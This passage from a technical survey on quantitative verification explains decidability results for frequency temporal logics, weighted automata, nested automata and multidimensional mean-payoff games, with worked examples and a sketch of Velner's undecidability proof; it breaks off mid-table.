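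Bollig and colleagues found a similar fragment of Frequency LTL in 2012. In it, a frequency-until cannot be negated, and its left side must be a plain LTL formula, though its right side may contain another frequency-until. Their algorithm keeps a balance for each frequency-until, like the one for the 95 per cent reliability limit, and the count can end where the right side holds only if the balance is at least 0. A frequency-until on the left side of another would start a new balance at every step, so the number of balances would have no limit. The algorithm builds a finite graph whose edges carry the changes to the balances, then uses integer inequalities to determine how often a path must go round each loop to meet all the conditions. The fragment can still express that there are equally many a's, b's and c's, because this requires neither nesting nor negation.

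One can restrict the model instead of the formula. *Model-checking Counting Temporal Logics on Flat Structures* (Decker, Habermehl and colleagues, 2017) studies several extensions of LTL and CTL that count how often properties hold, and shows that model checking becomes decidable on flat models. Fixing the length of the run also restores decidability, since only finitely many runs are then possible. *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events* (Antonelli, Buda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a logic for series of a predetermined length, and its survey of related work gives the same decidable fragments of LTL% and Frequency LTL.

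### Markov decision processes

Frequencies are particularly useful for systems with random failures, which can satisfy "rarely fails" but not "never fails". The usual model is a Markov decision process with finitely many states. In each state, a controller chooses an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. It may use randomness and may depend on everything that has happened so far. If no state offers a choice, the model is a Markov chain.

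Suppose a transmitter can send at high power, which succeeds with probability 0.99, or at low power, which succeeds with probability 0.9. If it uses high power for a share t of its messages, its long-run success rate is 0.9 + 0.09t. To reach 0.95, it must use high power for at least five ninths of its messages.

The variant of Frequency LTL for such models replaces the frequency-until with an operator G≥p. The formula G≥p φ holds on a run if the long-run share of steps where φ is true is at least p, with this share defined as a limit inferior or superior, as before. The problem is to decide whether some strategy makes a given formula true with at least a given probability.

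In *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (2015), Forejt and Krčál show that for Markov chains, computing this probability is no harder than for ordinary LTL. For Markov decision processes, they give an algorithm for the case where all frequency bounds equal 1. A bound of 1 still permits exceptions if they become ever rarer, as in the network that loses messages.

Other bounds are harder because guessing no longer works. Whether a message will get a reply before the next failure may depend on chance events that have not happened yet, and no single guess made before those events is right for all the ways they can turn out. The algorithm therefore needs a deterministic automaton, which has only one possible next state for each input.

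Forejt, Krčál and Křetínský (2015), in *Controller synthesis for MDPs and Frequency LTL\GU*, construct such automata for all formulas in which no "until" appears inside G or G≥p. They allow any frequency bound, and F inside these operators. The truth value of an F formula eventually stops changing. If confirmations occur infinitely often, "F confirmed" is true at every step, and if they stop, it is false from some step on, so its long-run share is 1 or 0. But the truth value of an "until" formula, such as "(not answer) U work" above, can keep changing.

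The algorithm combines the automaton with the model and looks for parts that a strategy can stay in forever. Within each such part, the best achievable probability of meeting the long-run conditions is either 0 or 1. The algorithm then maximises the probability of reaching a part where this probability is 1. The method takes doubly exponential time, as for ordinary LTL.

Forejt and colleagues give the example of a server that first waits to learn its role. If it becomes a load balancer, at least 99 per cent of steps must satisfy the condition that if there is a request, the server forwards it at the next step and eventually receives a confirmation. The percentage is of steps, not requests, and a step without a request satisfies the condition automatically. If requests arrive on fewer than 1 per cent of steps, a server that ignores them all still passes. An engineer who wants 99 per cent of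 requests forwarded has to divide the number forwarded by the number of requests, as with the average waiting time earlier.

The restriction on "until" is hard to remove. *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020), by Piribauer and Baier, shows that an algorithm for the full logic would also solve the Positivity problem. In that problem, each number in a sequence is a fixed linear combination of the preceding few, as in the Fibonacci sequence, and the task is to decide whether any number in the sequence is negative. When the paper appeared, mathematicians had worked on this problem for decades without finding a general algorithm. The result already holds for one fixed formula, which combines simple facts and "until" formulas inside a single G≥p, and for the question of whether that formula can hold with probability 1. If the operator contains just one formula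 of the form "a U b", that question is decidable. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) relates the result to a problem about optimising a total that can rise and fall before the process reaches a goal. These results do not prove that the full logic is undecidable for Markov decision processes.

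## Comparing weighted automata

The specifications so far compare a total or an average with a fixed number, such as 0.95 or 5. Often the acceptable value depends on the input, since a server may use more energy on a thousand requests than on ten. An engineer can then write a second automaton, the reference, that assigns a limit to every input, and ask whether the system ever exceeds that limit. This is the inclusion problem for weighted automata, which Daniel Krob proved undecidable in general in 1994. Whether an algorithm exists for a particular case depends mainly on which of the two automata is nondeterministic, meaning it can have several runs on the same input.

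### The cheapest run

A min-plus automaton is a finite automaton whose transitions have whole-number weights. The value of a run is the sum of its weights, and the value of a word is the smallest value of any run on it. The automaton is deterministic if it has one initial state and at most one transition for each state and letter, so each word has at most one run.

The standard example has two initial states and no transitions between them. In the first state, every a has weight 1 and every b has weight 0, and in the second the weights are reversed. The value of a word is the smaller of the two runs' total weights, which is the number of a's or the number of b's, whichever is smaller. On the word aab the totals are 2 and 1, so the value is 1. Which run has the smaller total depends on the whole word.

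Suppose this automaton is the reference, and the system is a machine that pays 1 whenever the input changes from one letter to the other. The system is deterministic, since it only has to remember the last letter. To compare the two, we run them side by side and subtract the system's weight from the reference's at each step:

| | a | b | a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
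| Reference, run that counts b's | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The word aba is a violation. One reference run with a lower total weight than the system's value is enough to prove this, because the reference's value is the minimum over its runs. The algorithm therefore only has to look for a path with a negative total in the combined graph, which a shortest-path method can do in polynomial time. In this example, the system's value for n copies of ab is 2n − 1 and the reference's is n, so the excess grows without limit.

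A nondeterministic system is much harder to check. To prove that it gives some word a higher value than the reference does, we have to show that every one of its runs on that word has a higher value. Subtraction no longer helps, because the negative of a minimum is a maximum, which a min-plus automaton generally cannot compute. *What's Decidable About Weighted Automata?* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, first version 2011) shows that the comparison takes polynomial time if the system is deterministic, whatever the reference, but is undecidable if the system is nondeterministic, even for a deterministic reference.

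In a max-plus automaton, the value of a word is the largest total weight of any of its runs. Such automata suit systems whose choices nobody controls, such as a program whose running time depends on scheduling. The system and the reference swap roles compared with the min-plus case. A single run of the system whose weight exceeds the reference's value for the same word proves a violation, so an algorithm can compare any system with a deterministic reference in polynomial time, and the difficulty comes from nondeterminism in the reference. This follows from the min-plus results by negating every weight.

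### A computation log and its checkers

Krob's proof uses a lot of algebra and starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, the undecidable question of whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. Almagor and colleagues instead reduce directly from two-counter machines. They use the question of whether a machine halts with both counters at zero, which is undecidable because ordinary halting is, and any program can be changed to empty its counters before it halts.

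The input word is now a log of the commands that a machine has supposedly carried out, such as "x + 1", "go to 5" or "halt". The log does not contain the values of the counters. Almagor and colleagues build an automaton from five parts, each of which tests for one kind of error:

- The command checker tests whether each command can follow the one before it. Its cost stays at 0 and rises to 1 if the log ends with "halt" at the right line.
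- For each counter, a positive-jump checker tests the jumps that the program may take only if the counter is positive. For the counter x, its running cost is x + 1. At each such jump, one run subtracts 1 and keeps the resulting cost to the end of the word. This cost is x, so it is 0 if the jump was wrong and at least 1 if it was right.
- For each counter, a zero-jump checker tests the jumps that require the counter to be zero. Its running cost is 1 − x. At each such jump, and at "halt", one run keeps its current cost, which is 1 if x is zero and at most 0 otherwise.

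If the earlier five-line program that moves x into y starts with both counters at 0, it should go straight from line 1 to line 5 and halt. The table shows each checker's lowest-weight run on each of three logs.

| Log | Commands | x positive | x zero | y positive | y zero | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to 5, halt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| go to 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| go to 2, x − 1, y + 1, go to 1, go to 5, halt | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

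The third log follows the order of the lines correctly, so the command checker detects no error. But the log jumps to line 2 while x is 0 and halts while y is 1, so two other checkers have runs of weight 0.

The value of a word is the minimum over all its runs, so a single error brings it down to 0 or below. A correct log has the value 1, the highest possible. So the machine halts with empty counters if and only if some word has the value 1. In LTL with running sums, the operator G applied the zero tests at every step. Here the automaton can start a new run at every test, and the minimum is taken over all of these runs.

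An algorithm for inclusion could solve the halting problem by comparing this automaton with a reference that assigns 0 to every word. The problem is undecidable even without negative weights. Adding 1 to every weight raises the value of each word by its length, so the automaton's weights become 0, 1 and 2, and the reference assigns each word its length. No algorithm can decide in general whether an automaton with these weights assigns any word a value greater than its length, even when the alphabet has only two letters.

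Equality is also undecidable, because an algorithm for it would decide inclusion. Given a system and a reference, we can build a third automaton that begins by choosing which of the two to run, so its value is the smaller of theirs. It is equal to the system exactly if the system's value never exceeds the reference's, which is the condition for inclusion.

### Which comparisons remain decidable

Almagor and colleagues also determine how hard it is to answer simpler questions about a single min-plus automaton and a number c. A word is "accepted" if the automaton has at least one run on it.

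| Question | Deterministic | Nondeterministic, no negative weights | Nondeterministic, any whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does some word cost less than c? | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Does every word cost less than c? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Does some word cost exactly c? | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Does every accepted word cost exactly c? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
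| Is there any upper limit on the cost? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

The second row is the threshold problem. Without negative weights, an algorithm can solve it by recording the lowest total weight of reaching each state and replacing every total above c with c, as with the capped sums that ordinary LTL can handle. For the automaton that counts a's and b's and c = 3, only 16 pairs of totals are possible. The word aaabbb leads to the pair (3, 3), so not every word has a weight below 3. The number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of states. In *Up-To Techniques for Weighted Systems*, Bonchi, König and Küpper (2017) implemented an algorithm that generates records only as needed and skips those whose result follows from others.

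Negative weights make the threshold problem undecidable, but the problem in the fourth row stays decidable. If a loop has a negative total, repeating it changes the value, so the answer is no. If there is no such loop, a standard shortest-path method can redistribute the weights so that none is negative, and the capped records work again.

As a result, for a nondeterministic system and a deterministic reference, it is undecidable whether the system ever gives a word a higher value than the reference does, but deciding whether the two always give the same value is PSPACE-complete. The algorithm first checks the easy direction, that the system's value is never lower. If this holds, the automaton for the difference between the two has no negative loop, and the other direction becomes a threshold problem without negative weights. If it fails, the two are not equal, and the algorithm does not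 need to check whether the system's value is higher on some other word.

An engineer may also be content with a rougher comparison. Daviaud, Purser and Tcheng (2023), in *The Big-O Problem for Max-Plus Automata is Decidable (PSPACE-Complete)*, ask whether there is a constant c such that

System(w) ≤ c · Reference(w) + c for every word w

In their example, the system's value is the length of the word, and the reference's value is the length of the longest block of a's or the number of b's, whichever is larger. If the word repeats "nine a's, then b" ten times, the system's value is 100 and the reference's is 10. If it repeats "n − 1 a's, then b" n times, the values are n² and n, so no constant is large enough.

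The problem is PSPACE-complete for max-plus automata with nonnegative weights. Earlier work settled the min-plus case, which follows a simpler rule. If any function of the reference's value bounds the system's value, then some constant multiple of the reference's value does too. The example above breaks this rule, because the system's value is bounded by the square of the reference's value plus that value, but not by any constant multiple of it. A positive answer rules out disproportionate growth, but c may be large, so a system whose value is always a thousand times the reference's passes the test.

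### When nondeterminism can be removed

A nondeterministic system causes no difficulty if it has a deterministic equivalent. Every ordinary finite automaton has one, but some min-plus automata do not. Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald (2025) proved in *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable* that an algorithm can determine whether a given min-plus automaton has a deterministic equivalent. The problem had been open since the 1990s.

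The natural way to remove the nondeterminism is to follow all runs at once. After each letter, we record the cheapest cost of reaching each state, subtract the smallest of these costs from all of them, and charge the amount subtracted to the new automaton's single run. On the word aab, the automaton that counts a's and b's gives the following records:

| Letter read | Costs before subtracting | Amount charged | New record |
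|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| a | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| a | 2, 0 | 0 | 2, 0 |
| b | 2, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 |

The total charge is 1, as it should be. But for each n, the word of n a's leads to a different record, (n, 0), so the new automaton would need infinitely many states.

A deterministic equivalent would need only finitely many states if it could drop any original state whose weight is far above the minimum, but here it cannot. After n a's, the run that counts a's is n above the other one, but it becomes the lowest if n + 1 b's follow. Such a word is a witness for a gap of n. In general, an automaton has a deterministic equivalent exactly if there is a number B such that no run more than B above the minimum can later become the lowest. If the second state (the one that counts b's) added 1 for every letter instead, its weight could also rise far above the first state's but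 never fall below it, so we could delete the second state.

The algorithm runs two searches in parallel. The first tests every deterministic automaton in turn for equality with the given automaton, which is decidable as described above, and so finds an equivalent one if it exists. The second must stop if no equivalent deterministic automaton exists, so it needs a finite certificate that there are gaps of every size.

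Finding a large gap and repeating a single loop in the word to enlarge it does not always produce such a certificate. Almagor and colleagues give an automaton for which no single loop works. It effectively keeps two numbers, p and r, above a minimum of 0. Each b adds 1 to p. Each a replaces r with the smaller of r + 1 and p, and then resets p to 0. A final letter c ends every run except the one with cost r. Raising r from 5 to 6 requires six b's followed by an a. Repeating those seven letters leaves r at 6, because p is again only 6 when the automaton reads the a. For r to keep growing, each block of b's must be longer than the last.

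Their solution is to add letters that stand for "repeat this word very many times". Such a letter keeps the transitions whose weight stays bounded when the word is repeated and removes those whose weight grows without limit. They call these cactus letters, because one can contain others, like the branching segments of a cactus. In the example, the first new letter stands for very many b's. After it, p is too large to matter, so the next a adds 1 to r. The second new letter stands for very many repetitions of "first new letter, then a", which make r grow without limit. The second letter followed by c therefore represents gaps of every size.

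Most of the proof shows that every automaton without a deterministic equivalent has a certificate of this kind. It uses the fact that patterns must recur in infinite sequences but doesn't establish how soon, so the 2025 paper gives no bound on the running time. The same three researchers, Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald, gave the first bound a few months later in *A Complexity Bound for Determinisation of Min-Plus Weighted Automata* (2026). They compute from the given automaton a number so large that any gap above it implies gaps of every size, so a single search for such a gap settles the question. The running time is primitive recursive, which means that a program can do the work using only loops whose number of rounds is known when they start. Such bounds can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials. The best known lower bound is only PSPACE-hardness.

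Costs can be compared as long as each word has at most one accepting run, even if the automaton has to guess. Such automata are called unambiguous. For example, an automaton that counts the a's in words ending in a and the b's in words ending in b has to guess the last letter at the start, but only the right guess leads to acceptance. One can negate the values of unambiguous automata, so the subtraction method works for them too. *Unambiguisability and Register Minimisation of Min-Plus Models* (Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald, 2025) proves that an algorithm can decide whether a min-plus automaton has an unambiguous equivalent. The proof reduces the problem to determinisation and uses a similar gap criterion, which compares only runs that both end in acceptance. The minimum of the number of a's and the number of b's fails this test as well.

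Almagor and colleagues also study a deterministic model that stores several numbers in registers and updates them by adding and taking minima. It can compute the same functions as min-plus automata, and with one register it is equivalent to a deterministic automaton. They prove that no algorithm can decide whether a machine with seven registers has an equivalent with fewer.

### Long-run averages on infinite words

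A limit-average automaton reads infinite words and assigns each run the long-run average of its weights. In *Mean-Payoff Automaton Expressions*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2010) define the value of a word as the highest value of any run on it. They note that inclusion is undecidable for nondeterministic limit-average automata, which follows from a result about games in which a player cannot see the whole position. Even the question of whether every word has at least a given value is undecidable.

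This is consistent with the result that LTL remains decidable with long-run averages, because in that logic each run of the system has its own averages and the algorithm only has to find one suitable run. Comparing nondeterministic automata requires checking, for every word, all the runs that an automaton could have taken on it. The counter-machine proof can then be adapted, even though the finite beginning of a run does not affect its long-run average. Suppose again that the run with the lowest average determines a word's value, and that the checkers can start afresh after each log. If the machine halts with empty counters, the word that repeats its correct log forever adds 1 per copy, so its long-run average is positive. If the machine does not halt with empty counters, every log contains an error, and some run on each word has an average of at most 0.

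Chatterjee and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the automata to be deterministic and allowing choices only outside them. A mean-payoff automaton expression is either a deterministic limit-average automaton or the maximum, minimum or sum of two expressions. For example, let A(w) and B(w) be the long-run shares of a's and b's in a word w, both taken as limits inferior. A one-state deterministic automaton can compute each, so min(A, B) is an expression. The corresponding function on finite words was the standard example of one that requires nondeterminism.

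The algorithm analyses expressions by computing which combinations of values their automata can have on the same word. In the example, the word "a forever" gives the point (1, 0) and "b forever" gives (0, 1). Words that end in a fixed loop give the points with rational coordinates on the line segment between these two. Alternating between a's and b's in ever longer phases can bring both limits inferior down to 0. Across all words, the possible points fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

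We can now use the triangle to answer questions about expressions. Its coordinates add up to at most 1, so min(A, B) is never above ½. The expressions max(A, B) and A + B differ by exactly min(A, B), so max(A, B) is never larger than A + B, and the greatest difference between them is ½. Chatterjee and colleagues give an algorithm that computes this greatest difference, or distance, for any two expressions. If a system exceeds its reference, the distance shows how large the excess could be.

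All the standard questions, including inclusion and equality, are decidable for expressions. The class is also closed under negation, because reversing the signs of an automaton's weights turns its limit inferior into a limit superior, which expressions may also use. Expressions and nondeterministic automata can each define functions that the other cannot.

### Average response time

Neither kind of automaton can compute an average response time, because the long-run average of a run never exceeds the largest weight in its automaton, while the average time between requests and grants can be arbitrarily large. *Nested Weighted Automata* solves this with two levels of automata. A master automaton reads the infinite word and can start a worker automaton at any step. Each worker reads a finite stretch of the word from that step, adds up its weights and returns the total. The master combines the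 returned values, for instance by taking their long-run average, and ignores steps at which it started no worker.

For response times, the master starts a worker at each request, and the worker counts the steps until the next grant. On the sequence

request, request, request, idle, request, grant, request, grant

the workers return 5, 4, 3, 1 and 1, which gives an average of 2.8 so far. Four workers are active at once just before the first grant. The controlled averages in the EF logic counted a repeated request as part of the same wait, whereas here each request has its own.

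An algorithm using at most exponential memory can decide whether some word has an average response time of at most a given number. The same holds for every nested automaton that takes the long-run average of sums without negative weights. If all accepting runs on a word give the same value, as they do for response times, it is also decidable whether every word stays within the limit. The reason is that waits above a certain bound can be made longer. During such a wait, the whole nested automaton must be in the same configuration twice, and one can repeat the part of the word in between. If such waits keep occurring, repeating these parts more and more times can make the wait of a request at step k longer than k² for infinitely many k, and the average becomes infinite. Otherwise all waits are bounded from some point on, and an ordinary limit-average automaton with a large but finite memory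 can compute the average.

Checking can be undecidable when workers' totals can both rise and fall. Suppose the master takes the largest returned value instead of the average. *Nested Weighted Automata* proves that it is then undecidable whether any word has a value of at most 0, even if all the automata are deterministic. The input is again the log of a two-counter machine. At each zero test, the master starts two workers that follow the counter until its next zero test. One returns the net change and the other returns its negative, so both results are at most 0 only if the net change is exactly 0. A third kind of worker checks the tests for positive values. The workers are the same for every machine, so limiting their size does not restore decidability.

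The paper left open whether the problem is decidable when such workers report to a master that takes the long-run average, and conjectured that it is. *Nested Weighted Limit-Average Automata of Bounded Width* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Otop, 2016) solved the problem for automata with at most k workers active at once. For a fixed k, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some word's value is at most a given threshold, as for automata without workers. If k is part of the input, the problem is PSPACE-complete. A server that accepts at most k pending requests meets the limit on active workers, and an algorithm can check whether a given nested automaton does.

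Comparing two nondeterministic nested automata by average response time is undecidable, because they include the ordinary limit-average automata, for which comparison is already undecidable. A deterministic specification avoids this problem and can be much smaller than an equivalent automaton without workers. For example, to specify the average number of resources that each of n processes uses, a deterministic nested automaton needs a number of states proportional to n, since each worker watches one process, while any equivalent automaton without workers needs exponentially many.

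Nested automata can also measure how much a system may change before it violates a specification. In an example from *Nested Weighted Automata*, two processes exchange packets over a channel that should deliver each packet at the next step. The workers count how late each packet arrives, and the master takes the longest delay. The algorithm can determine how much delay the channel may introduce before the processes violate a requirement.

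### Software for quantitative automata

The Quantitative Automata Kit (QuAK), released in 2024, was the first general tool for weighted automata on infinite words. It handles automata that take the long-run average of their weights, and those that take the largest or smallest weight, either over the whole run or among the weights that recur infinitely often. It can test emptiness, inclusion and equality, and monitor a running system. Inclusion is undecidable for nondeterministic limit-average automata, so QuAK's test for them needs a deterministic reference automaton. A 2025 version can also support its answer with a word that ends in a fixed loop, which an engineer can examine as a concrete input.

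All of these automata assign a number to one word at a time. *Quantitative Language Automata* (2025) introduces automata that assign a number to a whole system by combining the values of all the words it can produce. The combined value can be the lowest or highest value in a set of words, or the expected value for a random system. A specification can then limit a server's expected average response time while allowing a few runs to exceed the limit.

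## Games with several long-run averages

Inclusion compares an existing system with an existing reference. An engineer who still has to build a controller needs to know whether the controller can choose its moves so that the specification holds whatever the environment does. When the specification bounds several long-run averages, an algorithm can decide this question if all the bounds must hold together, but no algorithm can if the specification may combine bounds of every kind with "and" and "or".

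The model is a game on a finite graph in which the controller chooses the next state in some states and the environment chooses in the others. Each state adds an amount to each of several totals. As in Markov decision processes, a strategy may depend on the whole history. It has finite memory if a finite automaton can implement it, and it is memoryless if it depends only on the current state. Model checking is the special case in which only the environment has choices, and in that case all combinations of bounds on the long-run averages are decidable, even together with an LTL formula.

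### Two robots and a blocked aisle

Najib gives the example of two warehouse robots that carry oversized pallets together. The pallets come from a left and a right loading bay, which serve different production lines. At the staging area, each robot chooses a bay while the environment (the other traffic) either blocks the aisle or leaves it clear. If the robots choose the same bay and the aisle is clear, they make a delivery. Otherwise they enter a recovery state, and the environment cannot block their next attempt from there.

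| State | Left line | Right line |
|---|---|---|
| staging | 0 | 0 |
| left delivery | 4 | 0 |
| right delivery | 0 | 4 |
| recovery | −1 | −1 |

To find the long-run average, taken as a limit inferior, that the robots can guarantee to both lines, suppose they always agree and alternate between the bays. A left and a right delivery together take four steps. Each blocked attempt adds one step and subtracts 1 from each line's total.

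| Blocked attempts | Steps | Total for each line | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 1/3 |

The robots therefore guarantee each line an average of 1/3, and no strategy can guarantee both lines more. If the environment blocks the aisle whenever it can, every delivery comes after a visit to recovery. Each delivery then takes at least three steps and adds at most 4 − 2 = 2 to the two lines' combined total. The two averages add up to at most 2/3, so they cannot both exceed 1/3.

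The robots can guarantee more to one line by guaranteeing less to the other. If they make three left deliveries for each right one, they guarantee 2/3 to the left line and 0 to the right.

To alternate, the robots need one bit of memory to record which bay they served last. Without memory, they cannot guarantee both lines a positive average. If they always agree on the left bay at the staging area, the environment can leave the aisle clear, and the right line gets nothing. If they disagree there, every delivery starts from recovery, where their fixed choices serve at most one bay.

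### Bounds that must all hold

Adding the two lines is an example of a general method. Chatterjee and Velner (2012), in *Hyperplane Separation Technique for Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Games*, multiply each average by a non-negative factor and add the results, leaving a game with one average. If the environment can keep this average below the corresponding bound for some choice of factors, at least one of the original bounds must fail. For the robots, setting both factors to 1 rules out a common guarantee above 1/3.

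Chatterjee and Velner also prove the converse. If the environment has no suitable factors at any state, the controller can meet all the bounds by repeatedly choosing new factors according to the imbalance that has built up.

For a graph with n states and m edges, k averages and weights of absolute value at most W, their algorithm takes time proportional to at most

n² · m · k · W · (k · n · W)^(k² + 2k + 1)

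This is polynomial if k and W are fixed. They argue that this is the relevant case in practice, where a system may have a huge number of states but only two or three resources to track. Even with two averages, though, the last exponent is 9.

If the number of averages can vary, the problem is coNP-complete for limits inferior. Whenever the controller cannot meet the bounds, the environment has a memoryless strategy that stops it, and this strategy is a short certificate for the answer "no". Once the strategy is fixed, only the controller has choices left, and linear programming can confirm in polynomial time that no run meets the bounds.

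Limits superior are easier to combine because the controller only has to bring each average back up to its bound repeatedly. It can therefore work on one average at a time, in ever longer phases. *On the complexity of heterogeneous multidimensional quantitative games* (Bruyère, Hautem and Raskin, 2015) lists these results alongside those for other conditions. In the table below, all bounds are lower bounds, and the controller may use unlimited memory.

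| Condition on the long-run averages | Does the controller have a winning strategy? |
|---|---|
| one bound | in NP and in coNP |
| limit-superior bounds joined by "and" | in NP and in coNP |
| limit-inferior bounds joined by "and" | coNP-complete |
| limit-inferior bounds joined by "and" and "or" | decidable |
| both kinds joined by "and" and "or" | undecidable |

*Robust Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Games are Undecidable* shows that these games are undecidable when specifications may use "and", "or" and "not" freely, which is what "robust" means in the title. Having several averages does not by itself make a game undecidable.

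### A simulator and an accuser

Yaron Velner proves this theorem by building a game from a two-counter machine. One player, the simulator, must carry out the machine's commands, and the other, the accuser, watches for mistakes. The simulator has a winning strategy if and only if the machine never halts. Both players see everything that happens, whereas some earlier undecidability proofs for games with long-run averages relied on hiding part of the position from a player.

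A play begins with a reset phase, followed by a simulation. If the accuser objects, an accusation and another reset follow. For a counter x, the game keeps two running totals, "plus" and "minus", and compares them with a third, "guard". The reset brings the averages of plus and minus to about 1 and the average of guard to about −1.

Suppose the first reset takes 100 steps. Each command of the machine then also takes about 100 steps. At each of these steps guard falls by 1, and the other two totals depend on the command:

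- If x stays the same, plus and minus both rise by 1.
- If the command adds 1 to x, plus rises by 2 and minus stays the same.
- If the command subtracts 1 from x, minus rises by 2 and plus stays the same.

| After | x | Plus | Minus | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reset | 0 | 100 | 100 | −100 |
| a command that leaves x alone | 0 | 200 | 200 | −200 |
| x := x + 1 | 1 | 400 | 200 | −300 |

Plus is always 100 · x above the size of guard, and minus is always 100 · x below it, so a comparison with guard can replace a zero test.

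Suppose the machine now tests x, and the simulator falsely treats it as zero. The accuser can start a phase in which every step lowers minus by 1 and raises guard by 1. After 250 such steps, both totals are −50 and the play has lasted 550 steps, so both averages are −1/11.

If x had been zero, minus would have started this phase at 300 instead of 200. It would be at 50 after 250 steps and at −50 after 350 steps, but by then guard would be at +50. Against an honest simulator, the accuser cannot make minus negative while guard is still negative. If the simulator subtracts 1 from an empty counter, x becomes −1, and the accuser can expose this in the same way using plus.

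The simulator's winning condition contains the following part, with a plus and a minus for each of the two counters:

(LimInfAvg(plus) ≥ 0 and LimInfAvg(minus) ≥ 0) or LimSupAvg(guard) ≥ 0

One accusation does not settle the game, because long-run averages do not depend on any finite beginning. After each accusation, a new reset outweighs everything that came before, and the simulation starts again. The condition fails if the simulator cheats every time, because the average of plus or the average of minus then falls to some fixed negative value again and again, while the average of guard never rises above some negative number.

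If each command took only one step, long resets would make the simulation a negligible part of the play. Velner therefore uses two further totals to control how long each command lasts. During each command, one total runs down while the other fills up, and they swap roles for the next command. Another guard lets the accuser punish a simulator that makes this swap too early or too late. If the machine halts after N commands, each command takes up at least roughly 1/N of the play so far, which is enough for every error to show in the averages.

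The last two totals stop the simulator from staying in the reset phase forever. The game has ten averages in all: four for the counters, one for their guard, three for the hourglass and its guard, and these two.

If the machine halts, the simulator loses, because honest simulation leads to the halting state, where one of the last two totals falls forever, and dishonest simulation leads to accusations. If the machine never halts, the simulator wins by simulating honestly and making its rounding errors smaller after each reset.

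### Why the proof needs both kinds of limit

The condition above takes the limit inferior of plus and minus but the limit superior of guard. The proof would fail if the condition used the same kind of limit for all three.

If the condition used only limits inferior, the accuser could win against an honest simulator. Every reset brings guard's average back to about −1, so its limit inferior is always negative and the part after "or" never helps the simulator. The accuser could then make minus's limit inferior negative with false accusations. If the condition used only limits superior, the simulator could cheat freely, because every reset brings the averages of plus and minus back to about 1.

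The accuser wins if minus is negative infinitely often and guard is negative at every step from some point on, so the two must be negative at the same time infinitely often. If guard also only had to be negative infinitely often, the accuser could make the two negative at different times, and the game would no longer compare the totals at a single moment.

Velner points out that the versions with one kind of limit are decidable, using an algorithm that he and Alexander Rabinovich published in 2011. The algorithm covers all "and"/"or" combinations of lower bounds on limits inferior.

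A specification can mix the two kinds without mentioning both. Consider an assumption and a guarantee such as "if the long-run average load is at most 10, then the long-run average delay is at most 3", with both averages taken as limits superior. Without the "if", it becomes

LimSupAvg(load) > 10 or LimInfAvg(−delay) ≥ −3

which has the same form as part of Velner's condition. A particular game with this specification may be easy to solve, but a tool for all "and"/"or" combinations of such statements must sometimes fail.

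Velner's theorem also applies to LTL with long-run averages, so no algorithm can decide in general whether a controller could enforce a formula of this logic.

### Finite memory and Hilbert's tenth problem

The winning strategy in Velner's proof uses unlimited memory, because the simulator has to track ever longer phases. Real controllers have finite memory, and *Finite-Memory Strategy Synthesis for Robust Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Objectives* studies what they can achieve.

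Here Velner works with mean-payoff expressions like those used earlier to compare automata. For example, if the average response time should be at most 2.4 and the average energy use at most 7, the controller should keep

max(response time − 2.4, energy − 7)

at or below 0. "And" becomes a maximum and "or" a minimum.

An algorithm can compute the lowest value that finite-memory controllers can guarantee or approach. It can also decide whether some finite-memory controller guarantees a value strictly below a given threshold. But deciding whether one guarantees a value of at most the threshold is exactly as hard as Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals, which is to decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a rational solution.

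The problem involves rational numbers because a finite-memory controller can only divide its time among loops in rational proportions, such as 2/11 and 9/11. The environment can then mix the resulting averages in its own proportions. The best value the environment can reach is given by an expression that combines the controller's shares using addition and multiplication, so the controller needs rational shares that satisfy an inequality between such expressions.

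If the inequality is strict and some real shares satisfy it, nearby rational shares also satisfy it, because the value changes continuously. Alfred Tarski's algorithm for statements about real numbers can therefore decide whether such shares exist. An inequality with "at most" may have only irrational solutions, as in (x² − 2)² ≤ 0, whose only solutions are √2 and −√2. Unlimited memory makes irrational shares possible in the limit. For some expressions, the problem is decidable with unlimited memory, although the finite-memory version is as hard as Hilbert's problem.

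When Velner proved this equivalence, nobody knew whether Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals was decidable. It was still open in July 2026, according to *Q∖Z is diophantine over Q with 7 unknowns* (2026). By October, OpenAI had proved it undecidable. Sun (2026), in *38 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, showed that it remains undecidable for equations with 38 unknowns.

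Undecidability for integer solutions has been known since 1970. Transferring it to the rationals requires making rational unknowns behave like integers. Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *Why should Z be Diophantine in Q?*, explain the main strategy, which goes back to Thanases Pheidas. It uses an elliptic curve, a cubic equation whose solutions can be added to each other. On a suitable curve, a certain group of solutions consists exactly of the multiples of one solution P, so nP can stand for the integer n. A further equation has a solution for every integer but not for fractions such as 1/3, whose denominators contain an odd prime to an odd power. It does not exclude every fraction, so the proof also needs estimates of how large the numbers involved can be. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a shorter version that assumes three unproved conjectures, which OpenAI's proof does not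 need.

Together with Velner's equivalence, OpenAI's result means that the "at most" question is undecidable for finite-memory controllers as well. The results for expressions are now as follows:

| Question | Finite memory | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
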